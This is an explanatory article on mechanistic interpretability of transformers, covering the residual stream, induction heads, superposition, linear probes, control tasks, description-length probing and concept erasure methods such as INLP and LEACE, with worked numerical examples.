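# Reading the internal computations of transformers: probes, circuit analysis and checks on compiled models

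## What a transformer computes and what researchers try to read from it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. Most of this work studies transformers, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and almost every other current language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Engineers choose a transformer's layout, data and training objective. Training then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody writes down the procedure that the weights carry out.

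Researchers try to recover that procedure in two main ways. They train probes, small and usually linear models that predict a property of the text from the network's internal numbers. They also trace circuits, the parts of the network that together produce a behaviour. Both methods rely on a view of the transformer that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

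### From a prompt to a prediction

Given the prompt "We like visiting Aunt Sally, because Aunt", a good guess at the next word is "Sally". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives a similar example.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here there are eight, counting the comma. It then looks up a vector for each token in the embedding, a table learned in training. These eight vectors are the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. Gaperon, the mid-sized language model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions.

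Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on every position separately. The attention part consists of several heads running in parallel. At each position a head multiplies the residual vector by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v, all much shorter than the residual vector (often 64 or 128 numbers). To update position 8, the head compares that position's query with the key at every position s from 1 to 8:

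score(s) = q₈ · kₛ / √d, where d is the length of the query.

A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, turns them into positive weights A₁ to A₈ that sum to 1. The head then averages the values with these weights and multiplies by a fourth matrix, O, to get back to the length of the residual vector:

head output = O(A₁v₁ + A₂v₂ + … + A₈v₈).

An attention head uses queries and keys only to compute its weights, then uses those weights to average the values. Which positions a head reads is therefore separable from what it copies, and Elhage and colleagues build much of their analysis on this separation. In a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for language models, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The prediction comes from the last position, the only one with access to the whole prompt.

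Predicting "Sally" here takes two heads in different layers. In an early layer, a head at position 5 attends to the previous token and adds to the stream at "Sally" the information that this token was "Aunt". In a later layer, the query of another head at position 8, the second "Aunt", matches keys at positions that follow an "Aunt". Most of this head's attention weight therefore falls on position 5, and it copies "Sally" forward. Researchers call the later head an induction head. In small models without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in those with at least two attention layers, as one would expect if the later head depends on the earlier one.

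The MLP multiplies the residual vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The intermediate numbers are its neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the residual stream has dimensions. The original transformer used the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The role of MLPs is harder to describe than that of heads, but Barez and colleagues say they transform features and retrieve facts.

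Neither part overwrites the stream. At every position, a layer does this:

new residual vector = old residual vector + sum of head outputs + MLP output,

where the MLP works on the vector as it stands after the heads have added to it. (Models also rescale the vector before each part reads it. For any single input that amounts to little more than a change of scale, and most analyses leave it out of the formula.) Apply the rule layer after layer, and the final vector is the embedding plus everything that every head and every MLP has added along the way.

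An unembedding matrix, with one row per token in the vocabulary, turns the final vector h into scores, or logits, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The logit for "Sally" is u · h, where u is the row for "Sally". Since h is a sum, the logit is one too, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) spells out:

logit = u · embedding + Σ u · (head output) + Σ u · (MLP output).

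Researchers can therefore calculate how much a particular head in layer 12 added to the score for "Sally", but this measures only the head's direct effect. The early head in the example may add almost nothing to that score and still be indispensable, because it acts only through the induction head. For this reason, researchers study the connections between components as well as the components themselves.

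Some current models no longer fit the formula. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that replaces the single stream with several parallel ones, X, and updates them by X_new = B·X_old + C·F(A·X_old). A combines the streams into one ordinary vector for the layer F, and C spreads the layer's output across them. B mixes the streams with one another at every step, so old content no longer passes through unchanged. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model of this kind in *Ablate and Rescue* and warn that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly.

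### Features as directions

An activation is the vector of numbers a network computes at a given layer and token position while processing an input. The choice of coordinates in the residual stream is arbitrary, because rotating the stream and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it in the same way would leave the model's behavior exactly the same. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions in the space of activations instead of trying to interpret single coordinates.

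A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space. Candidates include "this text is in French" and "the preceding token was 'Aunt'". Researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) counts any function from texts to numbers as a feature, regardless of what a given model does with it. Barez and colleagues require that a feature predict the presence of a concept and also causally affect the model's behaviour. A successful probe has therefore found a feature under the looser definition but only a candidate under the stricter one.

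The linear representation hypothesis says that an activation h is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions,

h ≈ α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + α₃f₃ + …,

where fᵢ is the direction of feature i and αᵢ its strength on this input. If that is right, a dot product with a suitable vector is enough to read a feature off, and adding a multiple of fᵢ turns the feature up. In its strong form the hypothesis covers all features, in its weak form only some.

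The strong form looks false. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle, and several models place numbers on a spiral when adding. The weak form has plenty of support but is hard to refute, because a failure on one feature does not rule it out for others. Results also depend on how the feature is defined. Researchers trained a transformer, OthelloGPT, on move lists from the board game Othello and then looked for the board position in its activations. Linear probes distinguished black discs from white ones with 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99 per cent. The discs were the same, but the labels differed because "mine" changes colour with every turn. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity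 has a definite meaning only when it specifies the model, layer, feature definition and dataset.

### Superposition, with three features in two dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and text surely has more properties than that worth tracking. According to the superposition hypothesis, models store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks trained on artificial data do this.

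A small case is enough to see how it works. Put three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), f₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

We read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. The interference between two features is the dot product of their directions, which measures how much one shows up in the reading of the other. Here f₁ · f₂ = 1 × (−1/2) + 0 × √3/2 = −1/2, and the other two pairs give the same value because their directions are also 120 degrees apart, and the cosine of 120 degrees is −1/2. We now assume that each feature is either off or on at strength 1, and we pass the readings through a ReLU.

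| Features on | Activation | Readings for f₁, f₂, f₃ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| f₁ and f₂ | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is on, the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the reading is exact. When two are on, each is read at half its true strength. When all three are on, their directions cancel and the activation is the same as when none are on.

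Whether the arrangement is useful depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three is on in 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 0.7 per cent of inputs, so storing a third feature in two dimensions rarely causes interference. If each is on half the time, two or more coincide in half of all inputs. Elhage and colleagues observed this dependence when they trained a network with two dimensions on five features of unequal importance. When the features were on most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was off 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and interfere positively, by about 0.31. A ReLU alone does not remove positive interference,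 but a network can remove small amounts by subtracting a constant first.

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a model needs for linear probes to read each of m features to within a fixed error, when at most k features are on at once. They prove that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, and that the number cannot be much lower. Since m enters only through its logarithm, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. They also show that a probe can be accurate even if its weights point in a different direction from the one the model uses to write the feature. To read "cat" without interference from "happy", a probe's direction must be perpendicular to the direction for "happy", but it need not line up with the direction for "cat".

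In large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, and that sparse autoencoders recover many features that are easier to interpret than individual neurons. Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Barez and colleagues caution that neither observation is conclusive, since neurons can respond to unrelated things even when the model has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

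### Decodable, used, computed

A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given behaviour. The model's computation can be treated as a graph, with heads, MLPs or features as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, and a circuit is part of that graph. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the circuit would contain the two heads, the connection from the early head to the later one, and the path from the later head to the logits.

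A result about activations does not by itself establish a claim about a circuit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses the case of refusal. Suppose that a probe on the layer 15 activations of a chat model predicts very well whether the model will refuse a request. Refusal is then decodable at layer 15, but this does not show that the model uses what the probe reads, still less that layer 15 computes whether to refuse. Earlier layers might detect that the request mentions weapons, leaving a trace in layer 15 but triggering the refusal by some other route. The probe would then predict refusals just as well, even though deleting what it reads would not change any of the model's answers.

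Claims of use and of computation call for experiments that change the model's internal state:

- In ablation, researchers replace a component's output with zero, an average or its value on another input, and see what changes.
- In activation patching, they copy an activation from a run on one input into a run on another, and see whether the output moves towards that of the first input.
- In steering, they add a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations and see whether the behaviour shifts as predicted.

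Probe accuracy can be a poor guide to whether a model uses the information being probed. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer image transformer to count squares and rectangles, then probed and patched it. In the last layers, probes could read the total count from the positions of the objects with over 90 per cent accuracy, yet patching those positions had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but copying the activation of a single object from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, although that object was present in both. For language models, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that removing features that both the probe and the model rely on flips the output far more often than removing features that matter only to the probe.

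Showing that a model uses a property present at some layer does not show that the layer computes it. Whatever a head adds to the residual stream at layer 5 stays there until a later component cancels it, so a probe may still find it at layer 20. Patching the whole stream at layer 20 may also change the answer, even if that layer only let the information pass. To show that particular components compute a property, one has to intervene on them and on the connections between them, and even then other components may do the same job.

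### The missing answer key

Researchers cannot fully check their conclusions against the truth. They know which texts are in French, so they can count the errors of a probe for French, but those labels describe the texts, and the model may be tracking accented letters instead. They can test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and seeing whether the behaviour survives, but several different circuits may pass. Joshi and colleagues argue that such experiments narrow the field to a class of explanations that the available interventions cannot tell apart. They also argue that ablating a circuit measures the effect of that particular ablation without showing that the mechanism lies there and nowhere else. They point to evidence that automatic scores for descriptions of features can be high on random structure.

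Nobody knows what program a trained model has learned, so it is often unclear whether an interpretation of it has succeeded. *Tracr* (2023) addresses this problem with compiled models, which are transformers whose weights come directly from a human-written program.

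## How a probe is trained and what its score means

A probe is a small classifier trained by supervised learning on a model's internal vectors. Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model represents that a text is in French. They collect 2,000 texts and label each one French or not. They run every text through the model, whose weights stay frozen throughout, and save the residual vector at one layer and one token position. The position is usually the last token for a property of the whole text, and the word's own position for a property of a word. They train the probe to predict the labels from 1,600 of the saved vectors and measure its accuracy on the other 400. They then repeat this at each layer and plot accuracy against depth.

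Fitting a probe takes many passes over the data, so it is faster to save the vectors first than to recompute them on each pass. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) could run about 100 images a second through one network but read the saved vectors for 6,000 a second from disk.

Testing the probe on the 400 held-out texts can show that it has merely fitted its training examples, but not that the dataset was badly chosen. If the French texts all come from newspapers and the others from web forums, a probe that detects newspaper style will do very well on both the training texts and the held-out texts.

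### Three ways to fit a direction

For a property with two values, the usual probe is logistic regression. It gives an activation h the probability

p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

of having the property. Training has to find w, which has one weight per dimension of the activation, and the single number b. It picks the values that minimise

−Σ [yᵢ log p(hᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(hᵢ))] + λ‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is 1 if text i is French and 0 if it is not. The sum grows when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label. The last term penalises large weights, and researchers tune λ on a further set of examples. With more than two classes, w becomes a matrix with one row per class, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

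For a numerical property, such as the year in which an event took place, researchers use ridge regression, which minimises

Σ (yᵢ − w · hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖².

This has an exact solution. Subtract the averages from the activations and the labels, stack the activations as the rows of a matrix H and the labels in a vector y, and

w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ Hᵀy.

It also works for two classes, with labels 1 and −1.

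The third method needs no fitting at all. Take the average activation μ₁ of the French texts and the average μ₀ of the rest, and use the difference in means,

w = μ₁ − μ₀,

with the threshold halfway between the two averages.

These methods can give different results even on tidy data. For example, a model with a two-dimensional residual stream might mark a text as French by adding (2, 0) and record its formality by adding a multiple of (1, 1). Suppose the data contain three texts that are not French and three that are, with formality −2, 0 and 2 in each group. Both probes in the table classify a text as French when its score is above 1.

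| Text | Activation | Difference in means: h₁ | Ridge, λ = 0: h₁ − h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not French | (−2, −2) | −2 | 0 |
| Not French | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Not French | (2, 2) | 2 (wrong) | 0 |
| French | (0, −2) | 0 (wrong) | 2 |
| French | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| French | (4, 2) | 4 | 2 |

The two group averages are (2, 0) and (0, 0), so the difference-in-means probe reads only the first coordinate. That coordinate also contains formality, and the probe gets two texts wrong. For ridge regression, we first subtract the overall average (1, 0). HᵀH then has rows (22, 16) and (16, 16), and Hᵀy = (6, 0), so the solution with λ = 0 is w = (1, −1). This direction is perpendicular to (1, 1), so formality cancels and the probe classifies all six texts correctly. Logistic regression with a small λ gives the same direction. The model writes "French" along (1, 0), but the best direction for reading it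 is (1, −1), as we would expect from Garg and colleagues' argument about interference.

The larger the penalty λ, the less a probe corrects for other features in this way. At λ = 16 the ridge solution is (0.2, −0.1), and as λ grows further its direction approaches that of the difference in means, (1, 0). With 4,096 dimensions and a few hundred examples, a lightly penalised probe will correct for chance patterns, so the cruder difference in means may do better on new texts.

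### Image classes and syntax trees

Alain and Bengio trained softmax probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99 per cent of the validation images. The error was 94 per cent after the first of the network's 16 blocks, 77 per cent after the eighth and 31 per cent after the last. It fell at almost every step, although training directly pushes only the final layer to make the classes linearly separable.

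They also used probes to find a fault in a needlessly deep network, which had 128 layers and a shortcut past the first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes showed that the bypassed half was contributing nothing, which nobody could have seen from the loss. In another of their experiments, on images of handwritten digits, the random weights of an untrained network cut a probe's error from 8 per cent to 2, which is a reason to be careful with probe scores.

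Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for something more elaborate than a class label. A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word that governs it. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link away from "was", while "store", right next to "was" on the page, is four links away. Hewitt and Manning asked whether there is a matrix B for which

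‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

holds for every pair of words in every sentence. They fitted B by gradient descent on newspaper sentences with hand-made parses, minimising the average gap between the two sides. For a new sentence they computed all the predicted distances, joined up the words with the set of links whose total distance was smallest (a minimum spanning tree), and counted how many of the true links they had recovered. They tried this on BERT, an early transformer, and on ELMo, a recurrent network that was then its main rival.

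| Source of the tree | True links recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next, no probe | 48.9 |
| ELMo's word embeddings, without context | 26.8 |
| The same embeddings passed through an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

The untrained layer is the same size as ELMo's, so the rise from 59.8 to 77.0 is a fair estimate of what training added to ELMo's score. The comparison did not include an untrained BERT. Hewitt and Manning also varied the number of rows in B and found no gain beyond 64 or 128, in models whose vectors have 768 or 1,024 dimensions, so the information the probe uses takes up a small part of the space. A second probe, which uses ‖Bh‖² to predict a word's depth in the tree, identified the root of the sentence 90.1 per cent of the time in layer 16 of BERT-large, against 64.4 per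 cent for the untrained layer.

*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) still uses this method, fitting one probe at each checkpoint of the residual stream and scoring it separately for each grammatical relation. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a variant that also predicts the direction and label of each link.

It is harder to say how much of the 82.5 per cent is due to BERT. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the structural probe with a conventional parser that had equally few parameters and used the same kind of vectors. The parser recovered 11.1 percentage points more of the English links, but the probe did better on a second metric. In his blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt concedes that a probe cannot settle whether a model has learned syntax. It can only show whether the model encodes syntax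 in a form that particular probe can extract.

### Random tags for words

A probe has its own parameters, so it might learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, nearly every word in a test set of newspaper English also occurs in the training set, and it is usually easy to identify a word from the activation at its position. A probe can therefore do well by learning which tag goes with which word, such as "verb" with "walk" (an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025), without any information about the word's role in the sentence.

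Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this a probe can do. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept it fixed, so that "cat" might count as an adverb in every sentence. Nothing in the network's training could have taught it these tags. A probe can get them right only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and define

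selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

These are their results for the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, hidden layer of 1,000 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, hidden layer of 10 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score about the same on the real tags. But the large MLP learns random tags nearly as well, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining such probes, did not raise its selectivity, which went from 4.5 to 4.1. A probe with low selectivity could have memorised the real tags but did not necessarily do so, which leaves two possible explanations for its score. Even the linear probe learned 71.2 per cent of the random tags, far above chance.

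Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2 per cent on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy is higher on the first layer because it is closer to the raw embeddings, where words are easier to tell apart. On an untrained recurrent layer, selectivity was only 20.6, well below that of ELMo's second layer. Accuracy was 96.3 per cent, so close to the second layer's that accuracy alone would suggest training had added almost no information about parts of speech to that layer.

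Researchers have to design the control around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes two open language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, while they reason step by step. The probes predict whether patching a hidden state into another run will recover the right answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control therefore gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the true labels among the states at each position. The score is AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 main probes scored higher with the true labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, so they must be using information besides position.

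### Counting bits instead of errors

Selectivity depends on the size of the probe, which the researcher has to choose. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) wanted a score that reflects the effort needed to reach a given accuracy, without a search for the right settings. They imagine that Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so the message is short when the probe is confident and correct. But Bob does not start out with the probe, so the total number of bits has to account for that too.

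In their "online" version, Alice never sends the probe. She sends the first t₁ labels without compression, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both of them train the same probe on those labels, with the same random seed. She uses it to encode the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on through the dataset:

codelength = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(labels in the next block, given the probe trained on all earlier blocks).

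Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no labels are split into blocks of 100, 400 and 500, and the first 100 labels take 1 bit each. With one network's activations, a probe trained on those 100 gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, or 0.152 bits per label, so the total is 100 + 900 × 0.152 ≈ 237 bits. With a second network's activations, the probe is still at chance after 100 examples and reaches 0.9 only after 500, so the total is 500 + 500 × 0.152 ≈ 576 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the second needs far more data to get there.

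The other version counts the probe's description length directly. It puts a probability distribution over the probe's weights and adds the bits needed to describe that distribution to the bits needed for the labels, so every weight that needs a precise value lengthens the message. The two versions gave similar results.

Voita and Titov reran Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, one of the probes with low selectivity. On context-free embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7 per cent), because a word always has the same random tag, whereas its real tag can change with the sentence. But the random tags had a longer codelength, at 302 kilobits compared with 173 for the real ones. The gap was much wider in ELMo's first layer, at 515 kilobits compared with 96. When the codelength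 included the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, the hidden layers shrank to between 33 and 75 neurons for the real tags, but kept between 137 and 481 for the random ones.

Codelength also separated trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy did. For labelling phrases (noun phrase, verb phrase and so on), a probe scored 86.4 per cent on ELMo's first layer and 77.6 per cent on a version with random weights above the embeddings, while the codelengths were 570 and 1,081 kilobits. Codelength was also less sensitive to the random seed. Changing the seed could swap the accuracy ranking of ELMo's two layers, but their codelengths stayed well apart. Codelength still depends on the dataset and the kind of probe, so a different family of probes could give different lengths.

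### The network cannot add information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. If probing is supposed to measure how much information an activation contains about a property, there is a standard quantity for that, the mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property T, in bits, before seeing the activation R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average cross-entropy loss on new data, in bits per label, is never below it. Subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information between T and R, and the bound gets tighter as the loss falls. On this view, researchers have no reason to prefer simple probes and should use the most accurate one available, however large.

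Then comes the awkward part. Processing data can lose information but never create it, so an activation cannot tell us more about a sentence's syntax than the sentence itself does. Nor does it tell us less, provided that the network never maps two different sentences to the same vectors, since in principle one could then work backwards from the vectors to the sentence. For vectors of real numbers that is a mild assumption. It follows that

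I(T; BERT(S)) = I(T; S)

for any sentence S and any property T. The same goes for an untrained network that keeps its inputs distinct. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about English and tell us nothing about BERT.

Pimentel and colleagues suggest comparing the activation with something simpler computed from it, such as the identity of the word, and reporting the gain. They did this for multilingual BERT in eleven languages, using deep MLP probes. Their comparison was fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. In English, uncertainty about the part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with fastText and to 0.23 with BERT. For part of speech, BERT did no better than fastText in six of the eleven languages. For the labels on dependency links, which rely more on context, BERT was ahead in every language, but by at most 12 per cent of the total uncertainty.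 Some of the part-of-speech gains were negative, which the theory rules out. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to training their probes on finite data.

The best reply, which those negative gains suggest, is that information can be present but hard to extract. In 2016, Alain and Bengio had already found that their probes did better on deeper layers, even though deeper layers cannot contain more information than earlier ones. They illustrated this with a photograph of a lion beside the same image file printed as hexadecimal digits. The printout contains everything the picture does, but only the picture lets a person quickly see that there is a lion. On this account, networks rearrange information into a form that is easy to use, and a probe of limited power measures how far they have done so. Pimentel and colleagues accept that this is a sensible aim, but complain that nobody had defined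 "easy" rigorously. Codelength is one attempt at a definition. It increases with the data and weights that a probe needs, and an untrained network does worse on it despite all its mutual information.

They also criticise control tasks for being unlike real language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so a lookup table with no learned weights solves the task about as well as anything can. They add that memorising words is part of knowing a language, and see no reason to prefer probes that are bad at it. Later work found their own measure, gain, to be almost equivalent to selectivity, both in theory and in experiments, according to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the debate.

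A different criticism seems more damaging to the routine use of selectivity to rank probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the classifier with a prompt, so that the language model has to produce the tag itself and the probe has little room to learn anything. This method got 74.48 per cent of random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, although by Hewitt and Liang's reasoning it should have failed on them. It could do this because a random tag depends only on the word, and the word's identity is in the activations. A good score on a control task therefore doesn't come purely from what the probe has learned, and selectivity partly measures how easy it is to recognise words in a given layer.

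### Simple or complex probes

The argument for simple probes is that a complex one may compute the property itself. Barez and colleagues cite a result that a flexible enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to any chosen algorithm. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, an MLP probe often tagged the middle word of names like "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe usually got such names right. They suspect that the MLP combined two features it had detected separately, "ends in -s" and "is a name". If so, the mistake is not evidence about ELMo. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP made fewer mistakes overall, so anyone worried about misreading a network should want an even stronger probe.

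The argument for complex probes is that networks need not store everything linearly. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo to find each word's governing word in a sentence, an MLP reached 92.3 per cent, while a bilinear probe, the closest equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, reached 89.0. But the MLP scored slightly higher, 93.0 per cent, on the matching control task, so its extra three points are hard to credit to ELMo. A linear probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels, as happened when researchers labelled Othello discs black or white, and a bigger probe would have hidden that mistake.

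Researchers who favor powerful probes and those who favor simple ones are partly answering different questions. The strongest available probe is the right choice for testing whether a stored vector could leak someone's medical history, because an attacker would use it. A linear probe is better for finding out what the next layer can readily pick up, since heads and MLPs both begin with a linear step, though an MLP then applies a nonlinear one. Belinkov reports that later work by Pimentel and colleagues proposes trying a range of probes and publishing the whole trade-off between accuracy and complexity, so that researchers don't have to choose a single probe. Barez and colleagues recommend using the least expressive probe that is adequate and reporting control-task baselines and results across several seeds and data splits.

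A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because the property may be absent, the probe may be too simple, or there may be too few examples. Belinkov points out that any score depends on the probing dataset and the network's training data, as well as on the network and the probe. Popular models mostly differ in their training data, so when one scores higher than another on a probe, researchers cannot tell whether the design or the data caused the difference. They also have to choose the property in advance, and for a long time they chose from what linguists had already annotated, mostly in English.

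## Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A property that a probe can decode may be a by-product of something else the model represents, or information that no later component uses. To test whether the model uses the property, researchers either erase it and check whether the model still performs as well, or change its value and check whether the output changes to match.

### Erasing a property

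Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased grammatical properties from BERT and measured how well it could still predict words. Their algorithm, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the property, with weights w.
2. Subtract from every activation its component along w: h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w. The probe now gives every activation the same score.
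3. Train a new probe on the altered activations, and repeat until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the commonest label.

In the earlier example of six texts in two dimensions, the model adds (2, 0) for French and a multiple of (1, 1) for formality, and the best probe for French was w = (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves the non-French texts at (−2, −2), (0, 0) and (2, 2) and moves the French ones to (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (3, 3). The French texts still lie a little further along the diagonal, so a second probe gets four of the six right. A second round removes the diagonal too, which moves every text to (0, 0) and erases formality along with French.

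Each round of erasure removed one direction per label from BERT-base's 768-dimensional activations, so Elazar and colleagues compared every erasure in the last layer with the removal of the same number of random directions. Before any erasure, BERT predicted 94 per cent of words correctly, which was easy because the words were visible in its input.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words correct after erasure (%) | After random removal (%) |
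|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much erasing a property harmed BERT's predictions. Erasing parts of speech did a lot of harm, but erasing phrase boundaries did none, even though they were easy to decode. The result for dependency labels is weak evidence that BERT uses them, because the erasure left only 30 dimensions and random removal did almost as much harm. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words, so that BERT had to guess them from context, erasing coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy most on function words. Accuracy fell from 82 to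 17 per cent on determiners such as "the", but only from 43 to 34 per cent on nouns.

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated probing with a single exact step. It proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same average activation. The "if" direction holds because, with a convex loss, a linear probe's average loss on a class is never below its loss at the class's average activation. If all classes share one average, the probe's output at that average is the same for every class, so always guessing that output does at least as well as the probe.

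An eraser therefore only has to make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does this with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. It rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in all directions, finds the part of each activation that correlates with the property, scales that part back and subtracts it. With two classes this comes to

h′ = h − [c · Σ⁻¹(h − μ) / (c · Σ⁻¹c)] c,

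where c is the difference between the class averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. For the six texts, c = (2, 0) and Σ⁻¹c points along (1, −1), so LEACE measures French with the regression probe but subtracts it along the direction in which the model wrote it. The result is h′ = (h₂ + 1, h₂). A French text and another text of equal formality land on the same point, and formality survives.

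*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no property, and that equal average scores for the two classes do not force a probe's AUROC down to 0.5. If three French texts score −1, −1 and 2 and three non-French texts all score 0, the averages match, but a random French text scores below a random non-French text two times out of three.

In a rerun of amnesic probing on BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left the tags slightly decodable. The layer where removal had the largest effect also changed, from layer 6 with INLP to layer 11 with LEACE, which had only mild effects up to layer 8.

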